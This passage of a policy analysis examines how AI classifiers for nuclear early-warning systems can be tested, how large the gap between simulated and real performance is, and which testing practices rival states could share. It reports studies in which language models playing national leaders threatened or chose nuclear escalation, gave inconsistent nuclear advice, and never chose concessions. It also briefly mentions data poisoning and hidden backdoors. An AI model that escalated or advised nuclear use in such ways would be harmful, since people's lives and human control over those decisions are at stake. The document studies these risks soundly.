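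The sensor is probably easier to simulate accurately than the scene. *Validation of DIRSIG, an infrared synthetic scene generation model* traced most of that simulator's error to two programs, which predict the temperature of objects and compute how radiation travels through the scene. ASSET can model the atmosphere in several ways, and Fernandez compared the quick methods with the most detailed one, treating the detailed result as the truth. This comparison measures how far the quick methods depart from the detailed one, but only measurements of real air could show whether the detailed one is correct.

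Researchers have also checked plume models against satellite measurements. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling and simulation of infrared radiation from rocket plume at boosting stage*, computed a rocket's radiation layer by layer and reported that their brightness curve was highly similar to one measured by a satellite. Agreement on one curve is encouraging for that kind of rocket, but it doesn't test the model on other engines or fuels.

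Civilian satellites now provide many more opportunities for such checks. *Satellite signatures of the Roman Space Telescope launch* (2026), from CIMSS, a research institute at the University of Wisconsin, reports that the US weather satellite GOES-19 recorded a Falcon Heavy rocket leaving Florida on 30 August 2026. One minute after launch, the rocket appeared in 15 of the satellite's 16 wavelength bands. Engineers could simulate the same rocket in the same weather and compare the images. But CIMSS's *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES “see”?* estimates that a smaller rocket may be ten times dimmer, and that the satellite has to scan the area while the engines are at their brightest. Even at its fastest rate of one image every 30 seconds, the satellite would capture only about ten images of a five-minute engine burn.

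Sound validation of a simulator starts by naming its use, such as testing whether a classifier spots single launches of three known missile types, by day and by night. Engineers set aside some real launches that nobody used to tune the simulator. They simulate each one from its known rocket, time and weather, then compare the brightness curves, noise and classifier output with the real data. The result applies to that use, under conditions like those of the launches they set aside. Using the same simulator for a raid of 300 missiles would need new evidence. US military practice adds a step called accreditation, in which an official accepts a simulation for a stated purpose.

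A classifier that does well at 10 and 20 launches may not cope with 300. If a system follows fixed rules, an engineer can read the code and see whether the number of launches makes a difference. Porter and colleagues point out that testers cannot draw such conclusions about untried situations when they cannot inspect how a system works, as is the case with most learned classifiers.

### The parts that are guesses about an enemy

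Engineers can use physics to calculate how bright a known missile will look from orbit, but not to predict how many missiles an enemy will fire, or when.

| Part of a simulated attack | Real evidence to compare it with | What testers still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Plume and flight path | Test flights, space launches, recent missile attacks | The appearance of missiles nobody has watched fly |
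| Air, cloud and sunlight | Decades of satellite recordings | That the recordings include the worst combinations |
| Sensor noise | Measurements in the laboratory and in orbit | How the sensor changes with age |
| Raid size and timing | Salvos of shorter-range missiles | Number, spacing and launch sites, and the hour and weather an enemy would choose |
| Deception | Exercises, and decoys built by the testers' own side | What an enemy has built and kept secret |
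| Sensors damaged by nuclear explosions | Explosions in space up to 1962, and laboratory radiation tests | How today's satellites and radars would behave after a real explosion |

The last row is especially hard to improve. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can blind or damage satellites and disturb the upper atmosphere that radar beams pass through. The United States and the Soviet Union measured some of these effects in high-altitude tests, which ended in 1962, and a treaty banned such tests the next year. Engineers can expose a modern detector to radiation in a laboratory, but nobody has seen a modern warning network, with its satellites, radars and software, operate during a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

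Simulation results about an attack depend on the scenario simulated. In an invented example, a classifier misses 0.5% of launches in a raid of ten missiles, 2% in a raid of 200, and 30% in a raid of 200 with one satellite blinded. Each figure may be sound for its own scenario, but to combine them into one overall miss rate, testers must choose a weight for each scenario. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, the overall rate is about 0.9%. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same classifier's rate is about 8%. Because no record exists from which to choose the weights, testers should report the three figures separately.

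Simulations are better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. A single classifier failure in a realistic scenario is enough to justify an investigation. Some failures will turn out to be simulator errors, and checking them takes time. A run of successes shows only that the classifier works in the scenarios somebody wrote.

### Measuring the simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between a system's performance on simulated data and its performance in the real world. To measure it, developers train a classifier on simulated launches, then test it on simulated launches not used in training and on real ones. Suppose it catches 990 of 1,000 simulated launches (99%) and 54 of 60 real ones (90%). The measured gap is 9 percentage points. With only 60 real launches, though, the true detection rate on real launches could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%, so the gap could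 be from about 4 to 19 points.

Training a second classifier on real launches and testing it on the same 60 would also be useful. If the second classifier also catches 54, the simulated training data were probably as good as the real data for this purpose, and those launches are simply hard. If it catches 59, the simulator has left something out. Either way, the test covers only the kinds of launch that have taken place, so it can't measure the gap on a large nuclear raid, which matters most.

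Engineers who protect nuclear reactors from cyberattack have a similar shortage of examples. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) used eight signals from Purdue University's research reactor to try to detect an intruder who replaces live readings with older recorded ones. They trained a network to predict the readings a short time ahead, using only data from normal operation and no made-up attacks. Their system raises an alert when the readings stray too far from the prediction. It detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and fewer than 1% false positives.

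Dahm and colleagues avoided part of the simulation gap by training on real readings, which every day of normal operation supplies. Their result therefore does not measure that gap. A missile-warning centre could also train on its recordings of ordinary days, but it would then have to distinguish attacks from other unusual events, such as a new gas flare or an unannounced space launch. The reactor team needed further steps after the alert to separate false data from faulty equipment.

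Their evidence about missed attacks is weaker. They write that without real attack data it is impossible to test such methods fully, "especially the false negative rates". They also treated false readings that stayed very close to the true ones as undetectable and harmless. That is reasonable for a reactor, where an intruder has to move the readings some distance to do damage, but not for missile warning, where a barely visible launch may be as dangerous as a bright one.

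### When one simulator makes both the training and the test data

A test score can be very misleading when a classifier is trained and tested on data from the same simulator. Suppose the simulator omits the glint of low sun on high clouds. The classifier trains on 10,000 simulated scenes, then classifies another 10,000 without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate on scenes from this simulator is probably below 0.03%. In orbit, however, it may mistake the first glinting cloud for a launch. The test could not reveal this fault because neither the training scenes nor the test scenes included the glint.

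The Department of Defense's rule that the independent test set must share no instance with the training set would not catch this problem. All 10,000 test scenes are new, but they lack the cloud, just as the training scenes do. Testing on a million such scenes would not help, because it would lower the bound on the error rate without adding any glint.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a design paper for a proposed satellite system, has a simpler version of the same problem. It assumes that an intercontinental missile's plume emits 10 million watts per steradian (a unit of angle in three dimensions) and that the sensor's noise equals 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre. At about 36,000 kilometres, dividing the brightness by the square of the distance and then by the noise gives a signal 780,000 times the noise. The chance of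 detection is then almost exactly 1 for the missile, and close to 0 for a civilian jet at 10 watts per steradian. The paper describes these results as "validating" the system's ability to tell targets apart.

Both results follow from the chosen numbers. The calculation omits cloud, glint and absorption by the air, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. For the SR-71, a fast US reconnaissance aircraft, the paper assumes 100 watts per steradian and calculates a signal 7.8 times the noise and a 99.89% chance of detection. If the real noise were ten times higher, the same formula would give a chance below 0.01%. Such estimates are normal and useful in early design, before anyone has built the sensor, but they don't validate anything because they use no measurements.

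One remedy is to have a separate team build a second simulator for the test data. This helps with programming errors and one team's wrong choices, but it helps less when both teams start from the same source. Ye and colleagues, for example, took the properties of hot gases from a published database called HITEMP, which another team might easily use too. Similarly, if both teams rely on the same intelligence estimate of an enemy missile and it is wrong, their simulators will agree but both will be wrong.

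Another remedy is to put simulated objects into real images. *Improved Background Estimation for Gas Plume Identification in Hyperspectral Images* (2024) did this for gas leaks, implanting 640 simulated plumes in ten aerial or satellite-style images of the Los Angeles Basin. Because the backgrounds were real, they included ground and buildings that programmers did not have to anticipate. A warning centre could likewise add simulated raids to its recordings of ordinary days, which would already include sunlit cloud.

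The object itself would still be simulated. The gas plumes were almost always cooler than their surroundings and showed up by absorbing radiation, so a test on them reveals little about a hot plume that glows. The researchers also used a detection program to choose how strong to make each gas, so they partly determined its detection rate. In a launch test, a simulated rocket pasted into an old recording would not light up the cloud around it, as a real one does, unless someone added the effect.

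### Crises with no correct answer

In a simulated launch, testers know whether there was a missile. They can also check some of a decision-support system's work against known facts. They could write invented files of radar tracks, intelligence reports and launch notices, have the software condense each one to a page, and count how often it left out an announced space launch or got a missile count wrong.

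Advice is harder to test because, when the software recommends waiting or ranks one response above another, there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Real crises are few, and nobody knows how they would have turned out if the leaders had chosen differently. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from a US and a British institute, says that predicting conflicts with AI is difficult mainly because relevant events are rare and poorly recorded, and because the decisions of individuals are hard to model. It proposes a simulation platform, fed partly by synthetic data, that would run thousands of times to show how a conflict might break out. These runs would show the range of outcomes that follow from the model's assumptions about leaders, but more runs would not correct those assumptions if they were wrong.

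Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side chose without knowing the other's choice for that turn.

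Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. That figure includes alerts and demonstrations as well as more serious steps, so it does not mean that anyone used a weapon. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use, so some of those games may have involved only threats.

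All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule changed both to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up.

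GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines might explain some of the difference.

The sample is small for conclusions about any one model. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude never chose all-out war, but even if those appearances were independent, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as about one in five. The game's design may also have encouraged escalation. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and a scenario about a rising power said that the opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that the models' training, or their concern with reputation, may explain the lack of concessions. The requirement that every game end with a winner may also explain it.

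The experiment shows very little about how a deployed warning or decision system would behave. Payne tested commercial models in the role of national leader, with no officers or advisers to question them. A tool that prepares a briefing would have a different task, different instructions and people reading its output. The experiment does give testers a reason to be cautious about their own methods, because a model that seems restrained in an open-ended exercise may behave differently under time pressure, which is always present in nuclear warning.

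*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with simpler questions. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

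With no correct answers to compare against, Jensen and colleagues tested whether the models' answers stayed the same when nothing important had changed. They shuffled the options each time, and in the escalation scenarios the order made little difference. But the answers often changed when a prompt was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked such a model once could not tell from its answer that asking again might produce different advice.

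An adviser needs to be consistent, but passing a consistency test proves little because a system can give the same bad advice every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five answers matching for 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

Some changes to a question should change the answer. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. This difference might reflect a bias in the training data, or real differences in the two countries' circumstances and nuclear policies. Jensen and colleagues do not call it a bias, since that would require a neutral standard. They also had no human answers for comparison, and they note that experts can disagree sharply on such questions.

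The fixed options were a limitation. When a follow-up test added a "none of the above" choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of these arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Two of the researchers wrote all the scenarios, in English, and the results apply only to the model versions tested. Jensen and colleagues say that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently and needs its own tests.

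## Who has proposed sharing testing practices, and in what form?

Any state that puts AI into its warning or decision-support systems will face the same shortage of attack data, and it cannot see how its rivals are handling it. Since 2021, research institutes and expert groups have suggested that states tell one another how they test military AI. Their proposals range from a minister's speech to common standards with inspections, and several concern weapons in general.

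### Four measures from 2021

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described four testing measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. They worried that states would rush, because each has a reason to cut its own testing short if it expects its rival to field AI early. As examples of such pressure, they cited poison gas in the First World War and Germany's spending in the Second on jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

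Their answer was a set of confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps such as exchanging information or giving notice that lower the risk of war through misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Four of these concerned testing:

- Leaders could declare in public that military AI needs rigorous testing, preferably while spending more on it. Officials who want better testing could then cite the declaration inside their own ministries.
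- States could publish how they test without publishing what their systems can do. US policy on the legal review of new weapons already works this way: the United States urges other states to hold strict reviews but keeps its own private.
- States could agree on international standards for testing military AI. Nobody could enforce or verify these, but like-minded states could start using them.
- Civilian scientists could do research on AI safety together, much as US and Soviet crews cooperated in the Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

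The main objection to all the proposals except the public declarations is that they could help a rival learn to test well, and so to field AI weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre thought a state could limit this risk by sharing only an outline of its procedures. They left open whether a rival's reliable AI or its unreliable AI is the greater danger. The answer probably depends on the system. A state may want its rival's attack drones to malfunction, but it has much less reason to want faults in the rival's early-warning system, because a false alarm could lead the rival to launch missiles at its cities.

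Horowitz and Scharre offered the measures as preliminary ideas for research and discussion, and wrote that they did not specifically advocate any of them. They also did not apply the measures to nuclear systems. For nuclear operations, they proposed that humans should control every launch decision and that states should not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms such as drones. They did suggest that officers from rival militaries could use direct talks to ask each other about AI in nuclear operations, and these questions might cover testing.

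### A crisis among four fictional countries

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US research institute, studied AI in nuclear command systems with sponsorship from the State Department's arms control bureau. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's roundtables, workshops on both US coasts and a table-top exercise, in which players talk through a crisis without moving real forces. Participants included senior people from the State Department, the Department of Defense and the White House science office, along with AI researchers from industry.

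Players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. They first decided whether to bring AI into their nuclear systems, and then how to respond when an adversary did the same. Later rounds introduced software that merged several data streams, a decision-support system that relied on the merged stream, attacks on that system, and finally a targeting tool built into it. By the end, each tool depended on the ones before it, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

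Players put testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) among their top priorities for every system they were shown. They asked where the data came from, whether anyone could have tampered with it, and what would count as unexpected behaviour. They also complained about the lack of comprehensive accuracy figures.

The players soon began to worry about the other side's testing too. An adversary in a hurry might skip its tests, and its mistakes would then affect everyone. Some players saw this as a reason to help, since more reliable systems would make nuclear war less likely and sharing testing tools would let states "speak in the same language" when they measured performance.

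A common language matters when states compare test results. Suppose two states each report a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but one counts satellite frames and the other counts days. If a satellite takes a frame every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, the first state's system raises a false alarm about every 12 days, and the second's does so about once in 274 years. Unless the two states have agreed on what to count, their officials could conclude from the matching figures that the systems are equally safe.

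The opposite worry was that sharing too much would give adversaries intelligence and help them improve their own systems. Technical participants in the wider project thought states could standardise testing openly without revealing sensitive methods. Wehsener and colleagues report this view without a worked example and treat the balance between sharing too little and too much as unresolved.

The exercise is good evidence of what US officials and researchers worry about, but poor evidence of how rivals behave. Wehsener and colleagues wrote that Chinese and Russian views would ideally have been included, and that both governments had largely avoided talks on the subject. The belief that an adversary would skip its tests was therefore the players' own assumption. Wehsener and colleagues do not say how many players held each view. They add that decision-makers with little technical background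 would probably have produced very different results.

Some of the players' choices would have looked alarming to the adversary. They distrusted many of the AI systems but were willing to leave them on during the crisis to collect data on their accuracy. Some would test the systems this way but were uncomfortable using them. That resembles shadow operation, but an adversary that detected a system would not know whether anyone was acting on its output. Players also suggested telling the adversary that their systems were still in development, but it would have had little reason to believe them.

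### Agreeing on words first

The exercise also showed that people on the same side used the same words differently. To the AI researchers, "explainability" meant technical methods for making a model's workings easier to understand. Policymakers often used it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. A test report that described a system as explainable would therefore have given the two groups different impressions.

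Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, in which US and Chinese experts meet without representing their governments. The two teams decided that each would write its own glossary, so that each side could see exactly what the other meant by a term. The US team's glossary is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

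Members of both delegations have also written together about governing military AI, in Sisson and others' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Chinese and American experts have quietly continued to discuss subjects from terminology to confidence-building measures despite tension between their governments. A glossary contains no information about a warning system, which probably made it easier to agree on. It also omits most of what a tester would want to know, such as which cases the other side tests and what score counts as a pass.

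### From a speech to an inspection

Wehsener and colleagues end with scales that rank possible CBMs by the effort and cooperation they require. Scale 2.1, on AI safety and assurance, is the most explicit proposal for sharing the testing of nuclear systems in the documents discussed here.

One of the easier forms of sharing is a public statement. In the example given, a US official announces that the United States will write its own TEVV standards for nuclear weapon systems and be bound by them. Other states would learn that the standards exist, but not necessarily what they require.

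The middle options are national declarations, bilateral agreements, common practices within an alliance, talks between governments or experts, and a United Nations working group or consensus document. States could use these to agree on good testing practice for nuclear systems, or to share TEVV standards and capabilities with allies and "potentially adversaries". They could also simply acknowledge that AI systems can break and that nobody should treat them as permanently reliable.

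The most ambitious option from Wehsener and colleagues is for several countries to agree on standards for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and accept inspections to verify compliance. This goes well beyond what Horowitz and Scharre had suggested two years earlier, since they expected that nobody could verify common standards. Wehsener and colleagues do not explain what inspectors would look at or how a state could admit them to a command centre.

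Another weakness is that the scale ranks measures by effort and cooperation, which are poor guides to how much each measure would expose. Two governments could spend years negotiating a joint statement that reveals nothing, while one engineer could hand over a revealing test set in an afternoon. The scale also groups standards with capabilities, even though a testing tool could show a rival how to improve its own classifier and a written standard might only describe the required tests.

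Another scale covers data poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from. Suggestions include adversarial testing, cooperation on detecting poisoning, and common standards for combating it. The participants also wanted more red teams (groups that deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a trusted community in which they could exchange findings. One technical participant argued that red teams are necessary because tools for verifying AI will always fall short.

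### Twenty-two practices from a track 2 dialogue

The most detailed text on testing is *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (CNAS, 2024). According to CNAS, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, representing at least three nuclear-armed countries by nationality, completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of track 2 discussion and revision. They wanted to find out whether they could agree on principles for testing weapons and related systems that rely heavily on AI. Earlier meetings in the dialogue had included academics and former officials from several countries, including Russia, but CNAS does not list Russians among those who completed the paper.

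The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, lists 22 practices. Ten concern design and development, five deployment, and seven standards, incidents and confidence-building. They cover military AI in general and are not binding on any government. The text does not use the word "nuclear", but one practice mentions strategic command and control systems, a term that normally includes nuclear ones.

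Under Practice A, the experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. They accept that militaries may have to supplement real data with synthetic data, because there are few chances to observe military targets and adversaries try to prevent it. They also ask for measures to ensure the custody, provenance and quality of all data. For a missile-warning classifier, provenance records would let a reviewer notice that the training and test sets came from the same simulator. But none of the practices includes avoiding this overlap or measuring the gap between simulated and real performance. Supplementing real data also requires that some exist, and there are none for a large nuclear attack.

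Under Practice F, planners would specify when and how far they will test with simulations, how they will validate that testing, and how closely the simulations must match reality. The experts think this matters most for systems that adversaries will try to blind or deceive. They mention "digital twins", software replicas of a particular piece of equipment. Planners of a warning system could validate simulations of sensors and single launches, but in an honest plan they would have to admit that they cannot validate a simulated raid of several hundred missiles. That admission could be very useful to the officers who rely on the system, and perhaps to a rival.

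In practice M, the experts address errors with catastrophic consequences, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems". They say planners should identify these errors in advance and work out how to prevent, detect and remedy them, and red teams should challenge the design's assumptions before the system goes into service. Such a challenge could have helped before the false alarms of June 1980, when NORAD was testing its lines with messages in the format of a real attack report. An outsider who questioned that format might have found the danger without knowing that a chip was about to fail.

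Practice I covers large language models. When a system for critical decision support includes generative AI, its errors must stay "within negligible limits", which testers must specify and check. The experts give no figure. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a model leaves out an important fact less than once in 1,000 briefings. They could run that many on invented files. The model's advice has no correct answer to check against, so testers would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

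Practice S suggests standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" that involve military AI, in exercises or in operations. The standards could settle four questions:

- which incidents need an investigation, and whether it should stay within the state concerned;
- how investigators would get access to classified information, and what they could publish;
- what the state must do afterwards to fix the problem;
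- how much it should disclose to others.

An agreed standard of this kind could matter a great deal for nuclear warning, since no official Soviet or Russian investigation of the 1983 or 1995 alarms is public. But the practice mentions only exercises and operational deployments, so it might not cover a dangerous false alarm during shadow operation, before the new system enters service.

The practice closest to an exchange of testing methods is T, on public release. The experts say that states should publish aspects of how they approach TEVV, and should consider publishing these, where national security allows:

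- their documentation standards, and their policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled systems;
- the criteria that decide how rigorously they test safety-critical parts;
- the criteria for judging how severe a possible accident would be;
- their standards for legal reviews, and how they weigh AI risks within the risks of a larger system.

The list contains only procedures and criteria, not test results for named systems, so a government could follow the practice in full and still keep secret how well its classifier works. The US Department of Defense already follows part of the practice. It approved its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing for unlimited distribution, and its manual on operational testing of AI is also public.

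The wording is weaker on dealings with other states than on testing at home. "Must" appears several times in the practices on design and deployment and never in the seven on standards, incidents and confidence-building. Under practice R, governments "should" hold talks to learn from each other's experience, including with TEVV standards. Under practice U, they "should consider" which practices might form the basis of a legal or political instrument, and what enforcement, if any, would suit it. Practice V recommends the precautionary principle until states have more experience, which here means caution, pause and review before a state introduces something whose effects are unknown or disputed.

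The agreement shows that experts from rival states could settle on fairly specific wording about simulation and catastrophic error, which is more than their governments have published together. But the participants did not speak for their governments, and an expert can accept a sentence about strategic command systems more easily than a general can. Horowitz and Scharre had already noted that Track 2 talks carry little risk because they commit nobody, which also limits what they can achieve, though participants may later take what they learned into government.

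### Proposals for nuclear systems, 2024 to 2026

Several later proposals deal with nuclear systems directly but give less detail on how to test them. In *Beyond human-in-the-loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human oversight are not enough, and that states should agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. In November 2023, the European Leadership Network, a research group in London, published Saltini's report on how China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States view AI in NC3.

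An invented calculation shows how such a ceiling might work. Suppose states allow a chance of accidental launch of 1 in 1,000,000 a year. In one state, the satellites falsely report an attack once in ten years. The radars wrongly confirm such a report one time in 100, and leaders respond to a confirmed false report by launching one time in 100. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

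which is ten times over the ceiling. Testers could estimate the rate of false reports from past records. The figure for the radars holds only if no common-mode failure affects both sensors, and nobody can measure how leaders would respond. A state could therefore meet the ceiling on paper by assuming that its leaders are very cautious. Even so, a state that had to show its calculation would be telling others which safeguards it relies on, and they could ask how it had tested each one.

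In October 2025 Su and colleagues at SIPRI proposed that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate on strategic matters develop common frameworks for assessing AI risks across their nuclear forces. The United States and the United Kingdom would be an obvious pair. A framework could, for example, assign a lower risk to software that sorts satellite images than to software that merges satellite and radar warnings, and require stronger evidence for the second. Su and colleagues point to past work on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, as a model for this cooperation.

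Su and colleagues also want nuclear-armed states to adopt principles specific to AI in nuclear systems, including thorough TEVV standards and regular reviews. They expect most of the practical work to happen inside each state or with its contractors, because the systems are sensitive. Regulators could set tougher requirements for AI that might enter nuclear systems, following the European Union's AI Act, which ties a developer's duties to the level of risk. This could improve testing considerably without giving other states reason to feel safer, since it could all happen in secret.

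Sharing between rivals comes late in SIPRI's plan. States would first improve their crisis hotlines and issue national declarations on how they use AI in the nuclear domain, which a body such as the UN Security Council could then endorse. These steps could eventually lead nuclear-armed states to share best practices for safety protocols and set common safety and performance standards. SIPRI considers a new forum for this work unrealistic at present because the states distrust each other and differ widely in their use of military AI. In the meantime, existing meetings, such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, could develop ideas.

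In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a proposal addressed to Pentagon offices and US Strategic Command. The Federation expects AI to enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first, and lists hazards such as crews trusting the software too much, invented output and software weaknesses. The United States would use the framework to assess its own systems, and other states would learn from it only if the United States published it or discussed it with them.

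The Federation has also held two roundtables on the subject. Its *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarises a February 2025 meeting of nuclear policy experts, AI specialists, officials and academics. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) covers the second, held in February 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Participants in the second roundtable saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in NC3. Both documents record expert discussions and are not agreements.

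Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that had helped with the 2023 study, suggested an official US-China dialogue on military AI in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The dialogue would build on the November 2024 understanding in which presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Testing would be a natural subject for such a dialogue, but the paper proposes governance measures for military AI in general.

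After two years as a senior official in the US Department of Defense, Horowitz returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that the danger depends partly on whether people's trust in a system matches its real performance. Users tend to trust a new technology too much and miss its errors. Later they may trust it too little, and an officer who ignores a good system could fail to notice that a warning is false. He recommends training and education to bring trust into line with performance. Sharing sound test methods might also help, if it taught officers on each side what they can and cannot conclude from a good score.

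His section on confidence-building measures no longer lists the testing measures of 2021. He discusses human control over launch decisions, an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, and continued track 2 talks. He also suggests that the easiest measures may be a modern equivalent of permissive action links, in which states share technology or best practice that improves safety without improving capabilities, but he concedes that it is unclear how this could work technically. It is difficult in a warning system, for example, because a test that exposes false alarms also helps engineers build a more capable classifier.

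### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Parties | What they would share or agree | Formality | Nuclear systems named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Any states, alone or together | Public support for testing, test processes, standards, civilian safety research | Voluntary; options to examine | Yes, but not in the testing measures |
| Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | One state, allies or rivals | TEVV standards and capabilities | From an official's statement to an agreement with inspections | Yes |
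| *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, 2024 | All states with military AI | Test processes, criteria, lessons learned, incident standards | Expert text, binding on nobody | Only as strategic command and control |
| Saltini and Pan, 2024 | States with nuclear weapons | A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch | A common standard | Yes |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | Cooperating nuclear-armed states first, then others | Risk frameworks, TEVV principles, safety practices | From joint work to multilateral declarations | Yes |
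| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | US offices | A US method for assessing risks | Internal US policy | Yes |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Rivals, including the US and China | Practices that improve safety without adding capability | Informal | Yes |

The proposals with the most detail on testing are the least specific to nuclear forces. The 22 practices cover synthetic data, simulation and incident reports, but a warning centre would have to adapt them to a system that has never operated during a real attack. SIPRI, Saltini and Pan, and Horowitz write about nuclear forces but do not say which test documents one state would send to another. Wehsener and colleagues come closest to combining nuclear forces with detail on testing, but they get no more specific than "standards" and "capabilities". None of these groups has listed the items in a warning system's test programme and judged whether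 a state could safely share each one.

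## What could be shared without exposing capabilities?

Whether an item could go on such a list depends on what a rival could do with it. Suppose a rival's planners read this invented sentence in a test report: "The classifier misses 4% of launches, mostly in low winter sun, and we halved that figure by adding simulated glint to the training data." The miss rate is performance information, which would help the planners judge whether a surprise attack could work. Knowing about the blind spot in low winter sun would help them decide when to attack. The use of simulated glint is know-how that their engineers could apply to improve their own warning system.

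*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes similar dangers in joint research on civilian AI safety. Such research might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, or expose sensitive information. The paper also warns that a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Giving away know-how does a state no harm if it wants its rival to have a reliable warning system. Many officials will still see it as a loss, and the ratings below count it as one.

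| Item | Reveals performance? | Reveals blind spots? | Reveals know-how? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | No | No | No | Publish |
| Descriptions of the testing process | No | Slightly, through what they leave out | Slightly | Publish |
| Documentation templates | No, if blank | Slightly, through the questions | Slightly | Publish blank forms, keep completed ones |
| Criteria for how much testing is enough | Somewhat, if they give figures | Slightly | Slightly | Publish with minimums or broad bands |
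| Scales of accident severity | No | No | No | Publish |
| Reports of past false alarms | Somewhat, through their number | Yes, until engineers fix the cause | Somewhat | Share edited reports after repairs |
| Public benchmark data | Not from civil sensors; somewhat from military ones | Not from civil sensors; somewhat from military ones | Slightly | Publish civil data, release military data in stages |
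| Methods for making synthetic data | Slightly | Somewhat, through scenes they cannot produce | Yes | Share methods for backgrounds, keep those for missiles |
| Simulators | Yes, with real settings | Yes, with real settings | Yes | Share a simple version with an invented satellite and missile |
| Error rates and alarm thresholds | Yes | Yes, if broken down by case | Slightly | Keep secret, apart from broad limits |
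| Signature libraries | Somewhat | Yes, through missing missiles | Yes | Keep secret, apart from a state's own space rockets |
| Models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep secret |

These ratings are judgements about each item on its own, but a rival would combine the items. A testing manual and ten short reports of false alarms might each be harmless, but together they could show which part of a warning system fails most often. The defence official who justified taking the Pentagon's test reports offline in 2026 raised the same danger.

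### Words, procedures and blank forms

Anyone in Moscow can read the public US manual on operational testing, which describes how American testers separate their data sets and excludes generative AI for now. The exclusion may indicate a gap in US testing, but it does not show whether any US warning system contains generative AI.

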